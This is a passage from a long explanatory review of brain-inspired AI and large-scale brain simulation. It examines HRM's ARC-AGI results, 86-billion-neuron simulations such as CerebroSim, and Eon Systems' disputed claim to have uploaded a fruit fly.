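The hierarchy of fast and slow modules accounts for only a small part of the result. With a single pass, the ordinary transformer did as well as HRM. The gap of about 5 points may also overstate the hierarchy's value, because HRM used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. Most of the gain came from repeatedly refining a draft answer, particularly during training. When limited to a single pass at test time, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. Wang and colleagues also took feedback loops from the brain, so the ablations do not remove every biological idea. But ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an older AI design, already had a similar loop.

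The training method also makes the claim of learning from 1,000 examples seem less remarkable. Sapient trained HRM on the demonstration pairs of 960 tasks, including the 400 it would later be tested on, though not on those tasks' test answers. It rotated the grids and swapped their colours to make up to 1,000 versions of each task, nearly a million in all, and gave each version its own identifier. When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives the new grid and the identifier but not the demonstration pairs, so it must have learned the rule for that identifier in training. It cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier it has never seen, although a person can do so after studying the examples for a minute.

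This also helps explain how the network can be so small. ARC Prize describes the general approach as training a network's weights to represent a program that solves the task. Such a network doesn't have to store information about language or anything else outside the puzzles.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor to HRM, confirmed the main finding. It keeps two states but updates both with one network. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives the ARC-AGI-1 score as 44.6 percent and notes that a single shared network was enough. Jolicoeur-Martineau also dropped the training shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as closer to biology, and got better results. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025)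 likewise attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence rather than hierarchy.

The smaller model has the same limitation as HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy falls to zero without the correct puzzle identifier, and that voting over many altered copies of a puzzle adds almost 11 points. A small model that repeats its calculations can still need a lot of computation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that sharing parameters reduces a model's size much more than its computation.

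Large models have since overtaken these scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5 percent for Anthropic's model on ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 percent at $0.52 per task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. HRM's 32 percent cost $1.48 per task, but that price included all of its training, whereas Gemini's excludes the enormous cost of creating the model. One can still argue that HRM is more efficient on this one kind of problem, but not that it reasons better.

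### Dragon Hatchling and Flapping Airplanes

Pathway, a start-up that raised a $10 million seed round in 2024, is trying to bring brain-like learning to language models. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), by the company's researchers, describes a network of simulated neurons in which only a small share are active at any moment. When two neurons are active together, the connection between them strengthens, as in Donald Hebb's 1949 theory of learning. The model uses these temporary changes to keep track of what it has read.

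On a GPU, the method becomes a form of linear attention, which China's SpikingBrain also uses. This supports the paper's claim to have found a mathematical link between transformers and models of the brain, but it doesn't show that the design performs better. Pathway reports that its design matches a GPT-2-type transformer trained on the same data, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Pathway's own staff designed the model, wrote the code and ran the experiments. The result makes the architecture worth testing at a larger scale, preferably by an independent group.

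Flapping Airplanes has much more money and has published less. According to The Decoder, the company raised $180 million from GV (Google's venture capital arm), Sequoia and Index to build AI that learns from less data. It estimates that people are between 100,000 and a million times more data-efficient than current models. The lower figure is plausible for language. If a child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, the 18 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are 180,000 times as many. But this calculation leaves out what the child sees and touches, and whatever evolution built into the brain.

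The company is considering new training objectives and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains nearly all neural networks. It was still focused on research when it announced the funding, so outsiders had no model to test. GV, which has a financial stake in the company, describes its investment in *Better Wings* as a bet against the industry's concentration on scale, and expects the next advance to come from something other than a bigger cluster of computers. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking up to $1 billion for a similar search for new architectures, though its case relies less on the brain.

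### How small the bets are

Sapient, Pathway and Flapping Airplanes raised about $212 million in these rounds. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. At that rate, the four companies spend $212 million in just over two and a half hours. If the $475 million for the chip company Unconventional AI is included, they spend the total in a little over eight hours.

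The comparison is rough, because start-ups spend their money over several years and mostly on people, while the larger sum pays for data centres that serve customers as well as researchers. Still, the difference is so large that the failure of brain-inspired companies to match the best language models is weak evidence against their ideas. Nobody has trained Dragon Hatchling with the resources used for Gemini. However, funding also goes to approaches that have produced results, and HRM shows that an inexpensive experiment can be enough to find out which part of a design is responsible for its performance.

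### The argument over NeuroAI

In 2023, Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues made the best-known case for more investment in the combined field of neuroscience and AI, which they call NeuroAI. Writing in *Nature Communications*, they urged governments to pay for basic research in it. Gershman quotes them as saying that neuroscience "has long been an essential driver of progress" in AI. The group included Hawkins of Numenta and Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, who both had a stake in the field.

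Zador and colleagues argue that AI is weakest at skills that animals share, such as moving through an unfamiliar place and handling objects. These skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years, far longer than language did. The researchers propose an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress that a chatbot's exam results do not. An artificial animal would have to behave like the real one, so an artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam.

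Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, accepts that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but thinks ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. His first example is the convolutional network, which dominated computer vision before transformers and which Hassabis and colleagues trace to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. The network applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. A filter 5 pixels square fits in 576 positions on a picture 28 pixels square, so sharing it means learning 25 numbers instead of 14,400. Sharing made the network practical, but it contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's finding that cells differ from place to place, with receptive fields (the areas of vision to which they respond) between 4 and 10 degrees wide.

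Gershman also examines temporal-difference learning, a method that updates each prediction from the next one and underlies DQN's target. Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote about animal conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same experiments. Only the 1990 work used the new algorithm, which Sutton had developed after 1981 by clarifying the engineering problem. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been enough to suggest the method, Sutton and Barto would have found it in 1981. The well-known evidence that dopamine neurons signal a similar prediction error came later still.

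Defenders of NeuroAI can reply that inspiration does not mean copying every detail, and that Hubel and Wiesel's work still suggested local filters arranged in layers. Gershman agrees that inspiration has to be loose, but objects that nobody can tell which details to keep without already having a theory of what the brain is computing, and such theories have usually come from mathematics and engineering. The history of experience replay fits his account better than it fits DeepMind's. Elastic weight consolidation is a better example for NeuroAI's defenders, although it has influenced AI far less than replay has.

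Others question whether engineers should look to biology at all. *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, a lecture from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's observation in their AI textbook that people succeeded in building aircraft when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. But birds did contribute to the design of aircraft. Wilbur Wright got his idea for steering from watching how they twist their wings, though he didn't copy their flapping.

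Gershman would use the brain mainly to check algorithms that engineers have already invented. If neuroscientists then find one in the brain, that is a reason to keep working on it. This is close to the second benefit that Hassabis and colleagues expected, so the two sides differ less about future research than about who deserves credit for past advances. Gershman also thinks biology could offer more guidance where energy is scarce. When Harvard set up an institute for natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb, as the brain is limited, but the directors did not take his advice.

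## 2023–2026: Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Since 2023, two Chinese teams have run simulations with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. IBM passed that number in 2012, but with wiring based on the macaque brain. The Chinese teams used scans of human brains to set how many neurons each region has and how strongly the regions connect. The scans do not show individual connections, so the teams used software to generate those at random.

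In the closest earlier work, published in 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K computer. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses and ran 578 times slower than real time. Yamazaki's team tested it on a reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. The simulated Purkinje cells, which carry the cerebellar cortex's output, fired 50 to 80 times a second. That is within the range experimenters have measured in various animals, but the range is wide, from 20 to 100 times a second.

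The table compares the two Chinese runs with two smaller projects. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer Chinese run and summarises a simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) presents software that the Jülich research centre in Germany wants to use on its exascale machine, JUPITER. Dashes mark details missing from the *CerebroSim* summary of the Fugaku run.

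| | Fudan's digital brain | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Jülich's software | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | About 9 million | 230 million (20 billion projected for JUPITER) | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 2.59 trillion (100 trillion projected) | 100 trillion |
| Hardware | 14,012 GPUs | 145,728 nodes | 1,024 GPUs of Italy's Leonardo | 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine |
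| Neuron model | Leaky integrate-and-fire, four receptor types | Biophysically detailed | Point neurons | Leaky integrate-and-fire |
| Source of wiring | Human scans, then chance | — | Chance | Human scans, then chance |
| Plasticity | None described | — | Cannot yet add or remove synapses during a run | None |
| Times slower than real time | 65–119 | — | About 15, for a macaque model with 4.1 million neurons | Not reported |
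| Validation | Fit to brain scans; prediction of picture ratings | — | Macaque model's spike statistics agree with older software | Spike plots for 5,638 neurons |

### Fudan's fit to brain scans

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai divided the brain into voxels, cubes 3 mm wide. MRI scans gave the density of neurons in each voxel, and diffusion scans gave the probability of a connection between any two voxels. PET scans gave the share of connections that leave a region, which ranged from about 13 percent in the cerebellum to 29 percent in the cortex.

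The model has an average of 1,000 incoming synapses per neuron in the cortex and subcortical regions, and 100 in the cerebellum and brainstem. For these averages to give a total of 47.8 trillion synapses, about half the neurons would have to be in the cortex and subcortical regions. In a real brain, about four-fifths are in the cerebellum, so either the published averages are very rough or the model distributes its neurons differently.

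The team then tuned the model to fMRI recordings of people viewing and judging pictures. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls over about ten seconds after neurons become active. Since the full model was too slow for repeated trials, they first estimated the synaptic settings on a network of 200 million neurons. The finished model's simulated signal correlated with the real one at over 0.98 in the regions that received the input and at 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, its predictions of people's emotional ratings of the pictures correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655.

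These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The team had adjusted the model to match the fMRI signal, so a high correlation partly reflects that adjustment. The signal also averages hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of spikes could produce the same average. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) makes a similar point about models of drugs and disease, where agreement with whole-brain signals does not identify a unique molecular cause. To show that simulating 86 billion neurons improves the match, the team would need to outperform a much coarser model fitted to the same scans.

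### More detail, fewer neurons

The Fugaku team, which also included Yamazaki, chose detail over size. It simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, whose 9 million neurons are about an eighth of those in the animal's brain. Each Fugaku node handled about 62 neurons, and each LineShine node 4.7 million. Fugaku performed about 800 million calculations a second for every neuron, and LineShine about 280,000. The comparison is rough because the machines differ and the two simulations may have run at different speeds relative to real time.

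Smaller models are also easier to test. In 2020 the Allen Institute for Brain Science published a model of part of the mouse's visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. The researchers simulated the response to moving stripes and compared the neurons' firing rates and direction preferences with electrode recordings from live mice. They also altered the model's circuits and used the results to predict how the real cortex is wired, and independent experiments confirmed some of the predictions. In 2023 another study found that the model's pattern of electric currents did not match the recordings. Changing the connection strengths and adding feedback improved the match. Neither 86-billion-neuron model has passed a comparable test against recordings of single cells.

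### The projection for JUPITER

Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the Jülich team had shown that a network could be scaled up to match the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections and run on JUPITER. Golosio and colleagues report no run on JUPITER, though readers could easily take Tangermann's wording to mean that the simulation had already run. Their largest simulation had 230 million neurons and used part of the Leonardo supercomputer, because the computing centre's rules did not allow them to use more of it.

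The researchers estimated what bigger networks would require. They had four processes on a single node each build its share of a much larger network, as if thousands of others were building the rest, and measured the time and memory this took. The test shows whether a network would fit in memory, but it doesn't simulate any neurons firing. The projected network for JUPITER has 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses as the largest one they ran.

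That network was also a benchmark, not a model of the cortex. It has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and every neuron receives 11,250 connections from randomly chosen neurons. For a more realistic test, the team used a model of 32 visual areas in the macaque, each represented by one square millimetre of cortex. The new software built this model in 56 seconds instead of 686, but ran it hardly any faster than the previous version did. The spikes had similar statistics in both versions, which is evidence that the new code works correctly but little evidence about the biology.

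### CerebroSim, step by step

CerebroSim comes from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. It ran on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen whose chief designer, Yutong Lu, also led the simulation work. The simulation therefore also showed what the machine could do, much as IBM's early runs had done for Blue Gene.

Feng and colleagues describe these steps:

1. An MRI scan shows how much grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, there is in each voxel. The program assigns neurons accordingly, with 16 billion in 18,432 voxels of cortex and 70 billion in 1,536 voxels covering the cerebellum, brainstem and other deeper structures.
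2. A diffusion scan gives the strength of the connections from each voxel to the others. The program divides each strength by the voxel's total to get a probability. If the strengths are 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 percent.
3. Inside each voxel, the program builds a small circuit of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. It draws the strength and delay of each synapse at random from a bell curve, and adds random background input.
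4. When neurons fire, the program bundles spikes that are travelling in the same direction through the machine. An average message is only 357 bytes long, while the network works best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes.
5. It sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses spare capacity to send later ones early. This works because signals in a brain take time to arrive. In the model the delay between processes is 76 time steps on average and can be as long as 354. A spike that arrives early waits until it is due, so the result does not change.
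6. At the destination, the program can work out the firing neuron's synapses afresh instead of looking them up in memory.

The last step relies on how computers generate random numbers. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. CerebroSim calculates the seed from the firing neuron's identity and a few other values, then uses the sequence to regenerate the neuron's targets and the strengths and delays of its synapses, so the neuron has the same synapses each time it fires.

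Bundling and early sending improved the program's overall performance by 59 to 262 percent compared with standard communication methods. With four times as many nodes, the whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster. It sustained 24.44 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 calculations a second), about 1.1 percent of the nodes' theoretical peak. Such a program is limited more by moving spikes and fetching data from memory than by arithmetic.

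This is an impressive engineering achievement, but the paper shows little about the brain. It reports a computing time of about 48 minutes but not the duration of the brain activity simulated, so nobody can calculate how far from real time the simulation ran. The only activity it shows comes from 5,638 neurons in four voxels, about one in 15 million of the model's neurons, in a normal and an epileptic version of the model. Feng and colleagues describe the epileptic version as more irregular and less stable, but do not compare either version with recordings from people. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals.

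They nevertheless claim that the system makes models of the human brain practical for studying disorders and testing treatments. The Virtual Epileptic Patient, which contains no individual neurons, is much closer to that goal because its developers fit it to each patient's seizures.

### Where to put 100 trillion synapses

A program that stores its synapses has to record at least the target, strength and delay of each one. If each of these takes 4 bytes, a synapse takes 12 bytes:

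100 trillion synapses × 12 bytes = 1.2 petabytes

Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. The 18,432 nodes in the run therefore had

18,432 × 64 gigabytes = 1.18 petabytes

of fast memory. The synapses alone would have filled all of it. They would fit easily into the 9.4 petabytes of slower memory, but the program spends much of its time fetching synapses, and Feng and colleagues found that it ran faster with them in fast memory.

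In a test on 144 nodes, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65 percent of the original, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8 percent. The paper does not explicitly state that the full run also regenerated its synapses.

Fudan's team had less memory. Its 14,012 GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, or 224 terabytes in total, while storing 47.8 trillion synapses at 12 bytes each would take 574 terabytes. Golosio and colleagues note that Fudan's software does not store individual synapses. Their own software does, and on Leonardo each GPU had 64 gigabytes for 2.53 billion synapses, or about 25 bytes per synapse. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would need about 39,500 such GPUs, nearly three times as many as Leonardo has.

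### Whose brain is it?

CerebroSim has 19,968 voxels, so its table of connections has about 400 million entries, or one number from the scan for every 250,000 synapses. The scan can determine what share of a neuron's connections should go to a particular voxel of cortex, but CerebroSim assigns those connections at random among the voxel's roughly 870,000 neurons.

The model therefore doesn't reproduce any individual's wiring, even if the scans come from one person. With a different random seed, the program would build another brain with the same regional statistics but almost entirely different connections. If memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, as most theories hold, the model contains none of the person's memories. The scans have the same limitation as the diary in the introduction.

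The model cannot acquire memories either, because its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues say they made this choice because evidence is lacking about how plasticity works across the whole brain. Regeneration would also make learning harder to add, because a regenerated synapse always returns to its original strength. The program would have to store every change, which would use up much of the computer memory that regeneration saves.

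A measured connectome would cause the same difficulty, because no short seed can reproduce the wiring of a real brain and the program would have to store it. Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of complete connectomes from files as future work on their software.

CerebroSim's synapse count is also on the low side. It has 100 trillion synapses for the whole brain. Estimates for the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and a relatively precise estimate for the neocortex alone is 164 trillion.

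### What a more detailed model would need

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of a mouse brain in real time for two designs, one with point neurons and one with five compartments per neuron. They put the cost at 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives these totals:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
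|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 70 million neurons: speed | 0.02 petaflops | 0.28 petaflops |
| Mouse: memory | 1.1 terabytes | 2.1 terabytes |
| Human, 86 billion neurons: speed | 26 petaflops | 344 petaflops |
| Human: memory | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |

The human figures are based on the assumption that simulating a human neuron takes as much computation as simulating a mouse neuron. This may overestimate the computation needed, since one study found that primate neurons receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons. At the speed CerebroSim sustained, a simulation requiring the high estimate would run about 14 times slower than real time, if communication did not slow it further.

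Five compartments per neuron is still a small number. Simulating a human brain in real time with ion channels in 1,000 segments per neuron would take around 86 exaflops, assuming about 1,000 calculations per segment for each simulated millisecond. That is almost 40 times the theoretical peak of the nodes CerebroSim used. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are memory and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing power. They consider the lack of biological data a more fundamental problem than either.

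Researchers also need many runs to fit a model and test it. At Fudan's reported speeds, simulating a ten-minute brain scan would take between 11 and 20 hours on 14,012 GPUs. Bossard and colleagues cite a detailed model of part of the rat's cortex that needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity. They argue that these computing demands make large spiking models poorly suited to repeated trials or to fitting individual people, and that simpler models of whole populations of neurons will remain necessary. Destexhe helped develop one such method, but the run times support the argument.

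### Diesmann and Nowotny on full scale

Markus Diesmann, a neurophysicist at Jülich and a co-author of Golosio's paper, has long argued for simulating the brain at full size. In 2013 he told Deutschlandfunk, a German radio station, that exascale computers would have enough memory to represent every synapse in a human brain. Memory was then the main obstacle. Since 2014, his software had been able to simulate only about 1 percent of the brain's neurons with all their connections, according to TOP500's *Software Breakthrough Paves the Way for Full Brain Simulations on Exascale Supercomputers*.

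His forecast about memory has proved fairly accurate. At 12 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would take up about a tenth of the memory in LineShine's 22,680 nodes, and 1,000 trillion, the highest estimate, would take up nearly all of it.

Diesmann makes a scientific argument for large simulations. According to Tangermann, he told New Scientist that a big network's abilities can differ in kind, and not only in degree, from those of a small one. A full-size model also does not need the artificial inputs that Blue Brain required.

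Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex replied that even if researchers can build simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". He objects that a simulation can have as many neurons as a brain without having its wiring, its synaptic strengths or the rules by which those strengths change. He does not oppose large simulations, and he and a colleague published a method for regenerating synapses on GPUs that Feng and colleagues cite as earlier work.

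Both can be right, because Diesmann's claim is about large networks in general, and a randomly wired one could support it without resembling anybody's brain. Researchers could test his claim by running the same model at several sizes and looking for behaviour that appears only in the largest. Feng and colleagues have quarter-brain, half-brain and whole-brain versions of CerebroSim, but so far they have compared only their speed.

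## 2024–2026: Fly brain models and private emulation ventures

Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly brain, so a simulation of it can use measured connections instead of random ones, though a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Sebastian Seung describes connectome-based simulation as an entirely new field. The first such model of the whole adult fly brain appeared in *Nature* in October 2024, alongside the map. Within two years, a start-up had used the model to claim that it had uploaded a fly.

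### One constant for 50 million synapses

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from an early release of the FlyWire map. Every neuron in their model is the same leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with a resting voltage of −52 mV, a threshold of −45 mV and a time constant of 20 ms. The map supplies the number of synapses between each pair, and one constant converts that number into a strength:

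w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them, which the team inferred from the chemical each neuron probably releases. When a neuron fires, w is added to a variable g in the receiving neuron, and two equations then govern that neuron, with time in milliseconds:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

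Suppose one neuron has 100 synapses onto another. A single spike adds 27.5 mV to g, but g fades so quickly that the receiving neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, peaking roughly 9 ms later. The neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, which would take two such spikes arriving together or one spike through about 160 synapses.

The team fitted only one number, the constant of 0.275 mV, and took the others from earlier research on flies. Networks trained to perform a task need far more adjustable numbers, 734 in one case that Shiu and colleagues cite. The team chose the constant so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model's basic response to sugar was therefore partly built in, so the evidence for the model comes from its other predictions.

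All the neurons are silent until an experimenter stimulates some of them. The team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at between 10 and 200 spikes a second and recorded which others responded. At the highest rate, 455 responded. The team then switched the 200 most active neurons on or off one at a time to see which affected MN9. One second of activity took about five minutes to compute on a single processor thread.

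The team tested the model's predictions in living flies, genetically modified so that light could activate or silence chosen neurons. Taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e were thought to attract flies to salt. The model correctly predicted that they would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch sensors connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, because the second also excites neurons that inhibit it. Recordings from flies showed the same difference, which would be hard to predict from the direct connections alone.

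### What the 95 percent accuracy measures

Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, wrote that this 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Human Progress reprinted the passage in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* applied the figure to a simulated fly's behaviour, although the 2024 model had no body.

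Shiu and colleagues give an overall accuracy of 91 percent for the 164 predictions they could test. The 95 percent probably comes from the largest of their experiments, in which they activated 106 types of neuron in the fly's main feeding region and watched whether the proboscis lifted:

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
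| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent, because most types have no effect on the proboscis. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause the movement, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on predictions outside this experiment was 84 percent. These are good results for a model with one fitted number, but they concern a few reflexes and are little evidence of how well it would predict a fly's behaviour in general.

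When the team raised or lowered the constant by 30 percent, overall accuracy fell only to 85–88 percent, so the results don't depend on its exact value. They depend more on the assumption that glutamate, a chemical that can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies, is inhibitory. When the team assumed it was excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-positive rate in the large experiment rose from 1 to 16 percent.

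When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation on the real map. This is evidence that the wiring matters, but the team had fitted the constant to the real map, which gives the real map the kind of advantage described in the introduction.

Some of the errors have clear causes. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that normally holds the movement back. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also omits hunger, learning and direct electrical connections between neurons.

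### How Eon gave the model a body

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, eventually wants to emulate a human brain. In March 2026 Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walked to a food source, stopped to clean its antennae and ate, next to a display of flickering neurons. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," and Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours.

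The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. It describes the project as the integration of existing parts. The brain was Shiu's model from 2024, and a second published model supplied activity for the visual system. The body was NeuroMechFly, which researchers at EPFL had built from X-ray scans of a real fly. It has 87 independent joints and runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates forces and contact. Eon connected the parts in a loop:

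1. An event in the virtual world activates the corresponding sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch sensors on the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the next 15 ms of activity.
3. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
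4. Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into movements of the joints for 15 ms. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which connect to about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Those 15,000 neurons control how each leg moves, but Eon simulated none of them. Its engineers compare the descending neurons to a steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a car's path without simulating the engine. They also chose by hand how strongly each neuron would affect the body. They called the visual neurons in the display "decorative" because those neurons had little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

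Shiu's earlier model had already produced the brain activity for grooming and feeding, so the new part was the connection to a body. Eon published the code for the brain but not for that connection, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, so outsiders could not inspect the new part.

### The dispute over the word "upload"

In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts that connecting the models was useful engineering, but he objects that the simulated body could already walk and groom. He argues that a short script with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" and "if there is sugar, feed" could have replaced the connectome and produced much the same video. The brain model may have been doing something meaningful, but a viewer could not tell from the fly's behaviour.

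Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a related point by giving the fly's body the nervous system of a roundworm, which has only about 300 neurons. They placed a trainable artificial network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, then used reinforcement learning to adjust that network until the "digital sphinx" walked like a real fly. A reviewer of the team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, wrote that its main purpose was to dispel Eon's "grandiose claims".

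A worm has no legs, so the realistic walking must have come from the training and the body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. The sphinx differs from Eon's system, though, because Brunton's team trained a network to make the worm's neurons useful for walking, while Eon's brain model only chose between behaviours that the controllers could already perform. A fairer test of Eon's claim would run its loop with the real connectome and with many shuffled ones, and count how often each fly eats when it reaches sugar and grooms when it is dusty. Shiu's shuffled simulations suggest that the real wiring would do better at feeding, but they also mean that much of this success would be due to the 2024 model.

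Supporters of brain emulation were among the critics. Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation, warns of "science by press release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and calls for agreed definitions and tests. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

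Andregg replied that uploading comes in different levels. That is reasonable for emulation, which researchers already grade by degree, but "upload" suggests that a particular animal now exists in a computer. Zeleznikow-Johnston points out that if Eon's fly counts as a partial upload, so do Shiu's 2024 model and any other model that uses real wiring. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The company's technical account supports Shiu's description rather than Andregg's.

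### The mouse within two years

Eon also announced that it would emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. Futurism reports that Wissner-Gross considers the step from fly to mouse a matter of scale. Eon does not appear to have reported any progress on the mouse emulation by mid-November 2026.

Shiu's method needs a complete connectome, and nobody has one for a mouse. Even Schons's optimistic plan for mapping a mouse brain would take about five years, longer than Eon has allowed for the entire emulation. Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a mouse-sized network of simple neurons fits on existing supercomputers.

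Fly and mouse brains also seem to differ in more than scale. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar from one individual to the next and that their wiring largely determines what they do. The neurons that serve as the fly's compass, for example, are physically arranged in a ring. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on learning. Using one constant for every synapse might therefore work much less well in a mouse, because it ignores differences between synapses that partly store the mouse's experiences.

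### The male fly map and the games

Janelia, with computing support from Google, released the next large map, a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord. A simulation built on it can in principle follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that move the muscles. Eon's simulation had instead used a few descending neurons to drive a ready-made controller.

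The release prompted a wave of online demonstrations. On 6 September 2026 the developer Alex Wormuth announced that he was training the fly's connectome to play the shooting game *Doom*. According to his description, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program translates the network's activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, two dopamine neurons receive a stimulus intended as reinforcement. The next day Jessica Paquette posted a video of a similar project for *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario jumps and repeatedly walks into walls. Others connected the map to *Minecraft*, a robot and cryptocurrency trading.

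Mineault looked for the source code behind these projects and found that most of them did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. He gives three reasons:

- Some barely use the senses. The creator of a fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music, said that it had been overtrained on one song and could not play others. A system that has memorised the movements for one song can perform them without paying much attention to the screen.
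- Others put a flexible, trainable program on top of the connectome. That program can learn to play from almost any activity it receives, as the network between the worm and the fly's legs did in Brunton's experiment.
- In some, the developers changed the connectome's own strengths by backpropagation. The result is an ordinary trained network that started with an unusual wiring diagram.

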